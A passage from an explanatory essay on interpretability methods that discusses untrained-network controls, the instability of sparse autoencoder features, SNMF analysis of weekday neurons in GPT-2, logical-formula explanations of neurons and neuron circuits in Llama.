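A separate search without predefined candidates found one feature in the random Mistral model. Its words included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo", which have no obvious connection. These results do not contradict those of Heap and colleagues, because a random network can easily have a feature for "trainers" but has had no training that would group "trainers" with "coaches". However, the control used only one random version of each model, so it shows little about how much such results vary.

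### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a general argument from controls of this kind. The title refers to an experiment by Bennett and colleagues (2009), who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis at the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared related to the emotional content of the photographs.

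The researchers tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 unrelated regions each have a 5% chance of passing a test, about 50 will pass. Requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests removes most of these false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduced the mistake in a BERT model with random weights. It recorded the model's activations on 300 film reviews and looked for patterns correlated with whether a review was positive or negative. Several correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold, although the model had not been trained. As with the salmon, a correction for multiple tests should remove them.

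The correction does not help with a feature such as "trainers", whose activations really do follow the word. For these cases, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as the accuracy of a label.
2. Run the whole analysis on the trained network.
3. Run it again on B networks with the same architecture and random weights.
4. Calculate p = (1 + k) / (B + 1), where k is the number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one.

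If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one does, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. Repeating the analysis takes more computation but does not require training more language models.

The paper applied this test to linear classifiers that read information from activations. On film reviews, classifiers using a trained BERT were much better than guessing at every layer, but none was significantly better than classifiers using 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only classifiers using the middle layers were significantly better than those using the random versions. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because random layers preserve a word's identity, which is a strong clue to its part of speech.

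A third experiment, an attempt to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, gave a more positive result. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to 38% by the last layer. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones, which is evidence that they add geographic information to what the embeddings already contain.

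A researcher could run the same test on Alammar's number and comma factors by feeding the counting text to 20 copies of DistilGPT-2 with random weights, running NMF with two factors on each, and measuring how closely the factors follow the numbers and commas. Every comma has the same token embedding, so a comma factor would probably appear in many of the random copies. Factors for the beginning, middle and end of a passage might appear too, because each position has its own embedding. If the trained model's factors followed the numbers and commas no more closely than the random copies' factors did, they would be evidence about the text and the architecture but would show little about what DistilGPT-2 learned.

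Passing the test does not prove that a label is correct, because training might change a score for reasons unrelated to the named concept. The result also depends on what the researchers randomize. The test measures what the later layers add if they keep the learned embeddings, and what training adds as a whole if they randomize everything. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, and this exemption would cover Alammar's visualisations.

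### Several explanations for the same evidence

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the deeper problem is non-identifiability, meaning the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. The small activation table with two exact factorizations is an example. Recording the same pattern more often would not help to choose between them.

Interventions can also mislead researchers. The paper describes a network in which two units, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting B to 0 never changes the output, so A seems to explain everything, but setting A to 0 instead makes B seem to explain everything. Setting either unit to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, which shows that both matter. In a large network, researchers may not know which intervention would reveal a second path from input to output.

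One might reply that simpler explanations are preferable. Here "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple, and both are incomplete.

### Units of the data and units of the model

Methods that look only at activations describe regularities in those activations, but the model may not compute with the units that describe the regularities best. This problem would remain even if the methods gave the same answer every time.

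Suppose that a layer represents the words "dog", "dogs", "car" and "cars" by adding two directions, one for singular or plural and another for animal or vehicle. Later layers use the first to choose a verb and the second to choose a topic. An autoencoder with four features could describe the activations in two ways:

| Features | Active for "dogs" | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| Singular, plural, animal, vehicle | Plural and animal | 1 + 1 = 2 |
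| "Dog", "dogs", "car", "cars" | "Dogs" | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The calculation assumes that the four directions in the first row are at right angles and that every feature has length 1. Both sets rebuild the activations perfectly, but the second uses fewer active features and less total strength, so its training penalty is lower. A feature labelled "dogs" would fire on exactly the right word, and its label would get a perfect score. But the model's choice of verb would depend on a plural direction that does not appear in the list.

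An untrained control would not reveal this mistake, because the example network is trained and the words are real, but an intervention could. Replacing the singular direction with the plural one on "car" should change the verb from "is" to "are" while the topic stays the same.

Another remedy is to choose features based on how later layers use them, using information such as gradients or the weights applied to the activations. The weights alone might show that a network separates A from B, but we need examples to find out what A and B are.

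In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders recover the right units when those units are known. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 features and the correct number of active ones, which researchers would not know for a real model.

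When all directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions. One closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones.

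This is strong evidence that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee the right features. The artificial data may be harder or easier than real activations. Failure is also not inevitable, since TopK succeeded in the first case.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested partly random autoencoders on real language models, including the autoencoders whose label scores are given in the BERT discussion. One version kept every feature's output direction within 37 degrees of a random starting direction, and explained only about 6% less variation than a normally trained autoencoder. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that limit still leaves considerable room to learn, so the result does not show that completely random directions work almost as well.

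### Features that change with the random start

If an autoencoder finds the model's own units, a second one trained the same way should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

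Features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one autoencoder with one in the other and makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once for the weights that detect a feature and once for its output direction. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both similarities were at least 0.7, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

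Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for an autoencoder with about 131,000 features trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B. Even with nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

Features found in both autoencoders had better labels on average, but some found in only one also had labels that scored well. One such feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The feature's closest match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. A good label therefore does not show that a feature would appear in another autoencoder.

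Agreement between runs increased with more training and decreased with more features. It was also higher for older autoencoders that penalise total strength than for TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders for GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. The most stable method is not necessarily the most accurate, since TopK did best on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues. Agreement can also be misleading if the runs are not independent. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, had the same random seed.

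A feature that does not recur may still reflect something real. If a model has more usable features than an autoencoder has room for, each run may find a different selection. Two runs may also divide the same space differently. For example, one autoencoder could cover a plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another could cover the same plane with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every feature's best match would have a similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared.

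*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) distinguishes in its title between individual features, which can vary between runs, and the subspaces they belong to, which recur. If so, it would be safer to name the subspace than any one direction in it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

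Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Someone looking for legal citations can use the Supreme Court feature if it works on new texts, whether or not another training run would find it. Calling it "the model's Supreme Court feature" is a stronger claim, because a different random start might produce a different set of units for the same text.

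Researchers are also trying to make features more stable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) studies how constraining the autoencoder's weights affects its features, and measures agreement between runs with the method of Paulo and Belrose. Greater stability would make it easier for different groups to study the same feature, but they would still need an untrained control. A feature for the word "trainers" in a random network might recur in every run because the word has the same embedding every time.

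## Neurons shared between the days of the week

Even a random network can have a factor for the word "Monday", because every "Monday" enters the network as the same vector. But amplifying that factor's neurons should not make "Monday" a more likely next word, because no training has connected them to that output. When Shafran and colleagues amplified such neurons in trained models, they found that one group in GPT-2 Large promotes all seven days of the week and smaller groups each promote a single day. This is more direct evidence of compositional roles than the earlier cases provide.

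### Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization

Their method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF), starts from the same kind of activation table as NMF:

A ≈ Z Y, with no negative numbers in Y

Z holds the factors and Y their strengths, as F and S did in NMF, but the weights in Z can be negative. The algorithm alternates between two updates:

Z ← A Yᵀ (Y Yᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Y ← Y × √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋ Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊ Y) )

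The first update uses the current strengths to find the weights that best rebuild the table. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The second update corrects the strengths. Its outer multiplication, division and square root are applied entry by entry. [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X, and [X]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries. Both set all other entries to zero.

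Suppose a factor gives two neurons the weights 2 and −1, and their activations at some token are 4 and −2. The correct strength is 2. If we start at 1, the match between the factor and the activations is 2 × 4 + (−1) × (−2) = 10, and the match between the factor and itself is 2² + (−1)² = 5. The new strength is √(10/5) = 1.41, and further updates give 1.68, 1.83 and values closer to 2. At a token with activations of −4 and 2, the match is −10 and the strength drops to zero at once. A factor can therefore include neurons with negative activations, but its strength cannot be negative.

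Each time, the algorithm also keeps only the largest 1% of the weights in each factor by absolute value and sets the others to zero. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 feed-forward neurons, so each factor contains about 143. Alammar's number factor contained 5,449 neurons, or 30% of the total.

SNMF suits modern models better than NMF because it doesn't discard negative activations. But allowing negative weights also allows more solutions. The small table from the counting example, [3 1 3 1; 1 3 1 3], can now be factored exactly with weights (5, −1) and (−1, 5), at strengths 2/3 and 1/3 on numbers and 1/3 and 2/3 on commas. NMF would rule this out. SNMF's limit on the number of weights reduces the possible solutions again. If each factor could keep only one weight, the only exact solution would have one neuron per factor. The division into factors therefore depends partly on the percentage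 of weights that the researcher chooses to keep.

To see which words a factor promotes, Shafran and colleagues compare its output vector with the model's vocabulary.

### Detection and steering

Shafran and colleagues tested their factors mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google. They took 20 concepts from Neuronpedia and had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, write ten sentences about each. They then factorized the activations on these 200 sentences, usually into 100 factors.

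The detection test checks whether a factor responds to its label in new sentences. GPT-4o-mini read the passages where the factor was strongest and wrote a label, then wrote five sentences that fitted the label and five on unrelated topics. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the highest cosine similarity between the factor and the activations at any token. The score compares the averages:

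detection score = log (average for fitting sentences / average for unrelated sentences)

If the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A score of zero means the factor responds equally to both kinds of sentence. In Llama, the average score was 2.99 in layer 0, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in layer 31, the last layer. More than three quarters of the factors scored above zero.

These scores were comparable to those of large public sparse autoencoders and better than those of small autoencoders trained on the same 200 sentences. The small autoencoders were a weak baseline, because Shafran and colleagues found them hard to train on so little text. The test is also fairly easy, because a factor labelled "weekdays" would pass if it responded to sentences about weekdays and not to sentences about volcanoes, even if it also responded to months and holidays.

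The steering test measures whether amplifying a factor makes the model write about the labelled concept. The model continued the words "I think that" while the researchers added or subtracted the factor at seven strengths, which they set by how much the model's predictions changed. They collected eight continuations for each strength and direction, 112 in total. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 on both fluency and how well they expressed the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at each factor's best setting, and it is low if either rating is low.

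SNMF scored higher than both kinds of autoencoder in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, which needs labelled examples. That method averages the representations of 72 sentences about a concept and of 72 neutral ones, and uses the difference between the two averages as the direction for that concept.

The scores were low. In Llama, SNMF averaged 0.10 in layer 0 and peaked at 0.45 in layer 23, on a scale that goes up to 2. Steering in the early layers often made the text incoherent. In the later layers, GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels from the words that each factor promotes, so it is not surprising that amplifying a factor produced text that fitted its label. This makes the scores weaker evidence for the labels, but it doesn't explain why SNMF did better, because it applied to all the methods.

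Keeping 1% of the weights gave slightly better average steering scores than keeping 5% or 10% in all five layers tested. For detection, keeping 10% gave slightly higher averages in four of six layers. It is therefore unclear whether the smallest groups best describe when a concept appears.

GPT-4o-mini generated the sentences, labels and ratings, so its biases could have affected every stage. As a check, people rated 50 of the examples it had rated, and the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8. With only 50 examples, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.88. The agreement supports the ratings, but it doesn't show that each label is the best description of its factor.

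### Merging factors

If several factors share neurons, we can factorize them again. Write the first factorization as A ≈ Z₀Y₀. The algorithm then treats Z₀ as a new table and splits it into a smaller number of broader factors:

Z₀ ≈ Z₁Y₁, so A ≈ Z₁Y₁Y₀

Shafran and colleagues used 200 sentences about units of time to study GPT-2 Small. They started with 400 factors and reduced them to 200, then 100, then 50. Factors for single days merged into broader ones, including one for "Saturday", "Sunday" and "weekend", and eventually into one for days of the week.

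Some merging is inevitable when 400 factors are reduced to 50. To test whether the resulting hierarchy reflects the model, Shafran and colleagues ran a two-level version on 873 sentences about more varied subjects. They amplified each broad factor and each of the narrower factors under it, then compared the words that became more likely. In Llama, 46% of the words most promoted by the narrower factors were also among the 50 words most promoted by the broad factor. When they replaced the narrower factors with random ones, the overlap was 5%. In Gemma, the overlap was 37% with the narrower factors and 0% with random ones.

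They consider this strong evidence that the hierarchy exists in the model and is not produced by the method. I think the evidence is weaker, because the method builds broad factors to resemble the narrower ones beneath them. Even an average of two arbitrarily chosen factors, such as one for weekdays and one for pizza, would probably promote some words from each. Comparing the real hierarchy with such averages would be a better test than comparing it with random factors.

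### Amplifying the weekday neurons

Shafran and colleagues identified one factor for each day of the week and listed the neurons with the largest weights in each. All seven lists shared a core group of neurons. Saturday and Sunday shared additional neurons, as did the five working days. The day factors shared few neurons with randomly chosen factors.

They then gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that", amplified either the core group or the neurons exclusive to one day, and measured the change in the logit of each day's name. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities.

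| Amplified neurons | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday only | **2.0** | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | −3.3 | **0.5** | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Wednesday only | −2.7 | −3.2 | **2.5** | −2.7 | −4.3 | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | **4.5** | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Friday only | −2.9 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −1.6 | **1.3** | −1.9 | −2.6 |
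| Saturday only | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | **2.4** | 0.7 |
| Sunday only | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | **2.6** |
| Core group | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

The core group raised every day by between 4.7 and 6.0. Each exclusive group raised its own day more than any other, and 40 of the 42 changes to other days were negative. If the exclusive groups had nothing to do with particular days, the chance that all seven would favour their own day would be less than one in 800,000. Together, the core and exclusive neurons could produce a specific day, with the core neurons promoting days of the week in general and the exclusive neurons determining which one.

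Tuesday's neurons seem to work mainly by suppressing the other days. They raised the logit of "Tuesday" by only 0.5, but they lowered every other day's by at least 2.2. The model's choice between words depends on the differences between their logits, and these neurons raised "Tuesday" by 2.7 relative to "Wednesday", the day they lowered least. That makes "Tuesday" about 15 times as likely relative to "Wednesday" as it was before. By this measure, Saturday's neurons were the least specific, because they raised "Saturday" by 2.4 and "Sunday" by 0.7, a difference of only 1.7.

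The two positive changes to other days are Thursday's effect on "Wednesday" and Saturday's effect on "Sunday". Both involve neighbouring days, as do most of the other groups' strongest results. Apart from its own day, Monday's group was most favourable to "Sunday", Tuesday's to "Wednesday", Friday's to "Thursday" and Sunday's to "Monday". For Wednesday's group, "Thursday" tied with "Monday" and "Sunday". This fits the finding by Engels and colleagues (2025) that GPT-2 arranges the days in a circle with consecutive days close together. We should be cautious about a pattern found by looking through a finished table, but it suggests that the imperfect entries are not just noise. "Thursday and nearby days" may describe Thursday's neurons better than "Thursday".

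### What the weekday labels can claim

The weekday labels are well supported as descriptions of the texts where the factors are active, because Shafran and colleagues identified each factor from the passages where it was strongest.

The experiment provides little evidence that the factors fire on weekdays in general and on nothing else. The time-unit sentences used to study the hierarchy were all about time, so we cannot tell from them whether the same neurons also respond to unrelated subjects. The weekday neuron in GPT-2 XL, for example, also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia. To test this, we would need to measure the weekday factors on ordinary text, including related words that are not weekdays, such as "holiday", "yesterday" and the names of months.

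The interventions partly support the claim that the model uses these neurons for weekdays. They show that the neurons can make the model more likely to predict a day, but not that the model relies on them when it has to work out a day, because the prompt "I think that" does not call for one. A better test would use the prompt "The day after Wednesday is", replace the activations of Thursday's exclusive neurons with their averages, and measure whether "Thursday" becomes less likely.

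Shafran and colleagues did not report results for random groups of neurons in the weekday experiment. For the exclusive groups, comparing each group with the six others in the table partly makes up for this. If amplifying any group of neurons had the same effect, the highest values would not fall on the matching days.

The core group has no such comparison. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so an increase of about 5.5 in the logits of the seven days means little unless the logits of other words increased less. The core neurons might promote capitalised words, words for times or nouns in general. Measuring the logits of "January", "morning" and "Paris" would help distinguish these possibilities. Amplifying random groups of the same number of neurons would show how much the days' logits rise regardless of which neurons are chosen.

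The main tests used between 100 and 400 factors, while public sparse autoencoders often have tens of thousands of features. With more factors, the Thursday factor might split into one for dates, one for television schedules and one for Thanksgiving. In layer 12 of Gemma, however, detection became worse as the number of factors increased, perhaps because the sentences contained fewer concepts than there were factors. "Exclusive" also means only that a neuron is not among the main neurons for the other six days, so it could still be important for November or for a person's name.

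### Logical formulas for single neurons

The weekday experiment concerns many neurons that combine to represent one concept. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) uses "compositional" differently, to mean that a combination of concepts best describes a single neuron's behaviour. Its method would describe a core weekday neuron as "Monday OR Tuesday OR Wednesday" and so on, unless "weekday" was already an available concept.

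They measured how well a formula fits a neuron with intersection over union (IoU), the number of places where the neuron fires and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. If a neuron fires on 200 tokens, a formula is true on 100, and 60 tokens meet both conditions, the IoU is 60/240 = 0.25. The search for formulas starts with single concepts and adds one at a time with AND, OR or NOT, keeping the ten best formulas at each step.

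For one neuron in a network that classifies scenes, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts, including "pitch", "baseball field" and "tennis court" but excluding "football field", raised the IoU to 0.17. "Bullring" was a poor name for a neuron that responds to many kinds of sports field. On average, allowing ten concepts instead of one raised the IoU from 0.059 to 0.099, so even the longer formulas left most of the neurons' behaviour unexplained. The IoU also could not have fallen, because the best formula of up to ten concepts fits at least as well as the best single concept.

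Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of these neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and the other 31% were polysemantic. Which neurons count as meaningful depends on the reader. They counted "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" as meaningful because all three have vertical rails, although the dataset has no label for vertical rails. A reader who did not notice the rails would have called the neuron polysemantic.

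They also studied a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron fired when the second sentence contained "nobody". Changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" made the network wrongly answer that the sentences contradicted each other, an error that could be anticipated from the neuron's formula. In this network, the better a formula described a neuron, the less accurate the network tended to be when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). One possible reason is that neurons that have learned crude shortcuts are easier to describe.

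A 2021 survey, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, criticised Mu and Andreas for not checking whether their explanations reflect the model. The "nobody" example is a partial answer, but it was hand-picked. Mu and Andreas also warned against treating the formulas as causal proof that a network encodes a concept.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) pointed out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that the formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations, the top 0.5% in the image network. Their method groups activations into several ranges and finds a formula for each.

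La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, checked whether the usual step-by-step search finds the best formula. They compared it with a method that is guaranteed to do so, and the two returned different formulas for 9%, 23% and 39% of neurons in three image networks. The best formulas fit only slightly better. For the affected neurons in the first network, for example, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

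Formulas can differ more in meaning than in fit. The usual search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. But the dataset contains none, so this was never tested. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU and does not exclude them. A formula looks more precise than a phrase such as "related to", but it can also imply more than the data support.

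### Sparse combinations of neurons

Gurnee and colleagues, who found the French neuron in Pythia, used a method called sparse probing to look for concepts in small groups of neurons. They trained a classifier to recognise a chosen concept from the activations of at most k neurons. If k = 1 is enough, as it nearly was for French text, one neuron carries the information. If accuracy rises sharply when k goes from one to five, the information is probably spread over a small group.

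Such a group can identify a concept precisely even if every neuron in it is polysemantic. Suppose one neuron fires on "Monday" and "copper", and another fires on "Monday" and "Paris". Neither neuron alone identifies "Monday", but only "Monday" makes both fire. Here the overlap between the neurons identifies the day, whereas in Shafran and colleagues' account the core neurons represent a broad category and the exclusive neurons narrow it down. The same layer could use both mechanisms.

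Sparse probing, like logical formulas, needs a list of concepts in advance, so it can't discover a category that nobody thought to include. SNMF can discover one, but someone then has to name it. Sparse probing also shows only that the information is available in the activations. Testing whether the model uses that information requires the same kind of intervention as for the weekday groups.

### Circuits of individual neurons

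A circuit is a set of a model's units, and the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They also traced how the model answers the two-step question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin.

To estimate each neuron's influence, they used RelP, a method that multiplies the neuron's activation by a gradient. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed for the prompt in question, so it needs only one backward pass through the network. For this question, 257 neurons passed their threshold. They picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups:

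| Group | Neurons | Examples of their descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "Capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | "State" in English or several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | All mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The groups match the steps that Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found in another model with a different method. Arora and colleagues call the match striking, but they chose 9% of the neurons based on their descriptions and already knew the earlier study's findings. The descriptions also don't fully support some of the group names. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and it would be hard to guess the name "Say Austin" from the description "words ending in 'un'".

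The interventions are better evidence. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 that they chose for that group. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group did not change the top answer, so its name is better supported as a description of what the neurons respond to than of what they do here. Changing 23 of the other 234 neurons in the same way would show how much the results depend on which neurons the researchers selected.

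One neuron in the "say a capital" group, described as the word "is" in references to state capitals, had a consistent effect beyond this example. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. This supports a description of its function, such as "helps to turn a state into its capital", more directly than a list of texts would. In the 2023 study of GPT-2 XL, by contrast, no single neuron could change the model's answer on any task.

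Other recent studies find that small sets of neurons can account for particular behaviours. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* cites Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found sets of neurons that implement arithmetic rules of thumb, such as detecting whether a number is in a certain range. It also cites Tigges and colleagues (2026), who reported sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote short descriptions that predict when neurons fire strongly. A transcoder is a trained substitute for a feed-forward layer, meant to have clearer units than the original. According to the subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

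Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them. SNMF could be one way, but it groups neurons that fire together, and these may not be the neurons in a circuit, which are chosen for their influence on an answer. We could compare the two by tracing the circuit for "The day after Wednesday is" in GPT-2 Large and checking whether it contains the core weekday neurons and the neurons exclusive to Thursday. If most were missing, the weekday factors would describe neurons that can promote a day when amplified but that the model hardly uses to answer this question.
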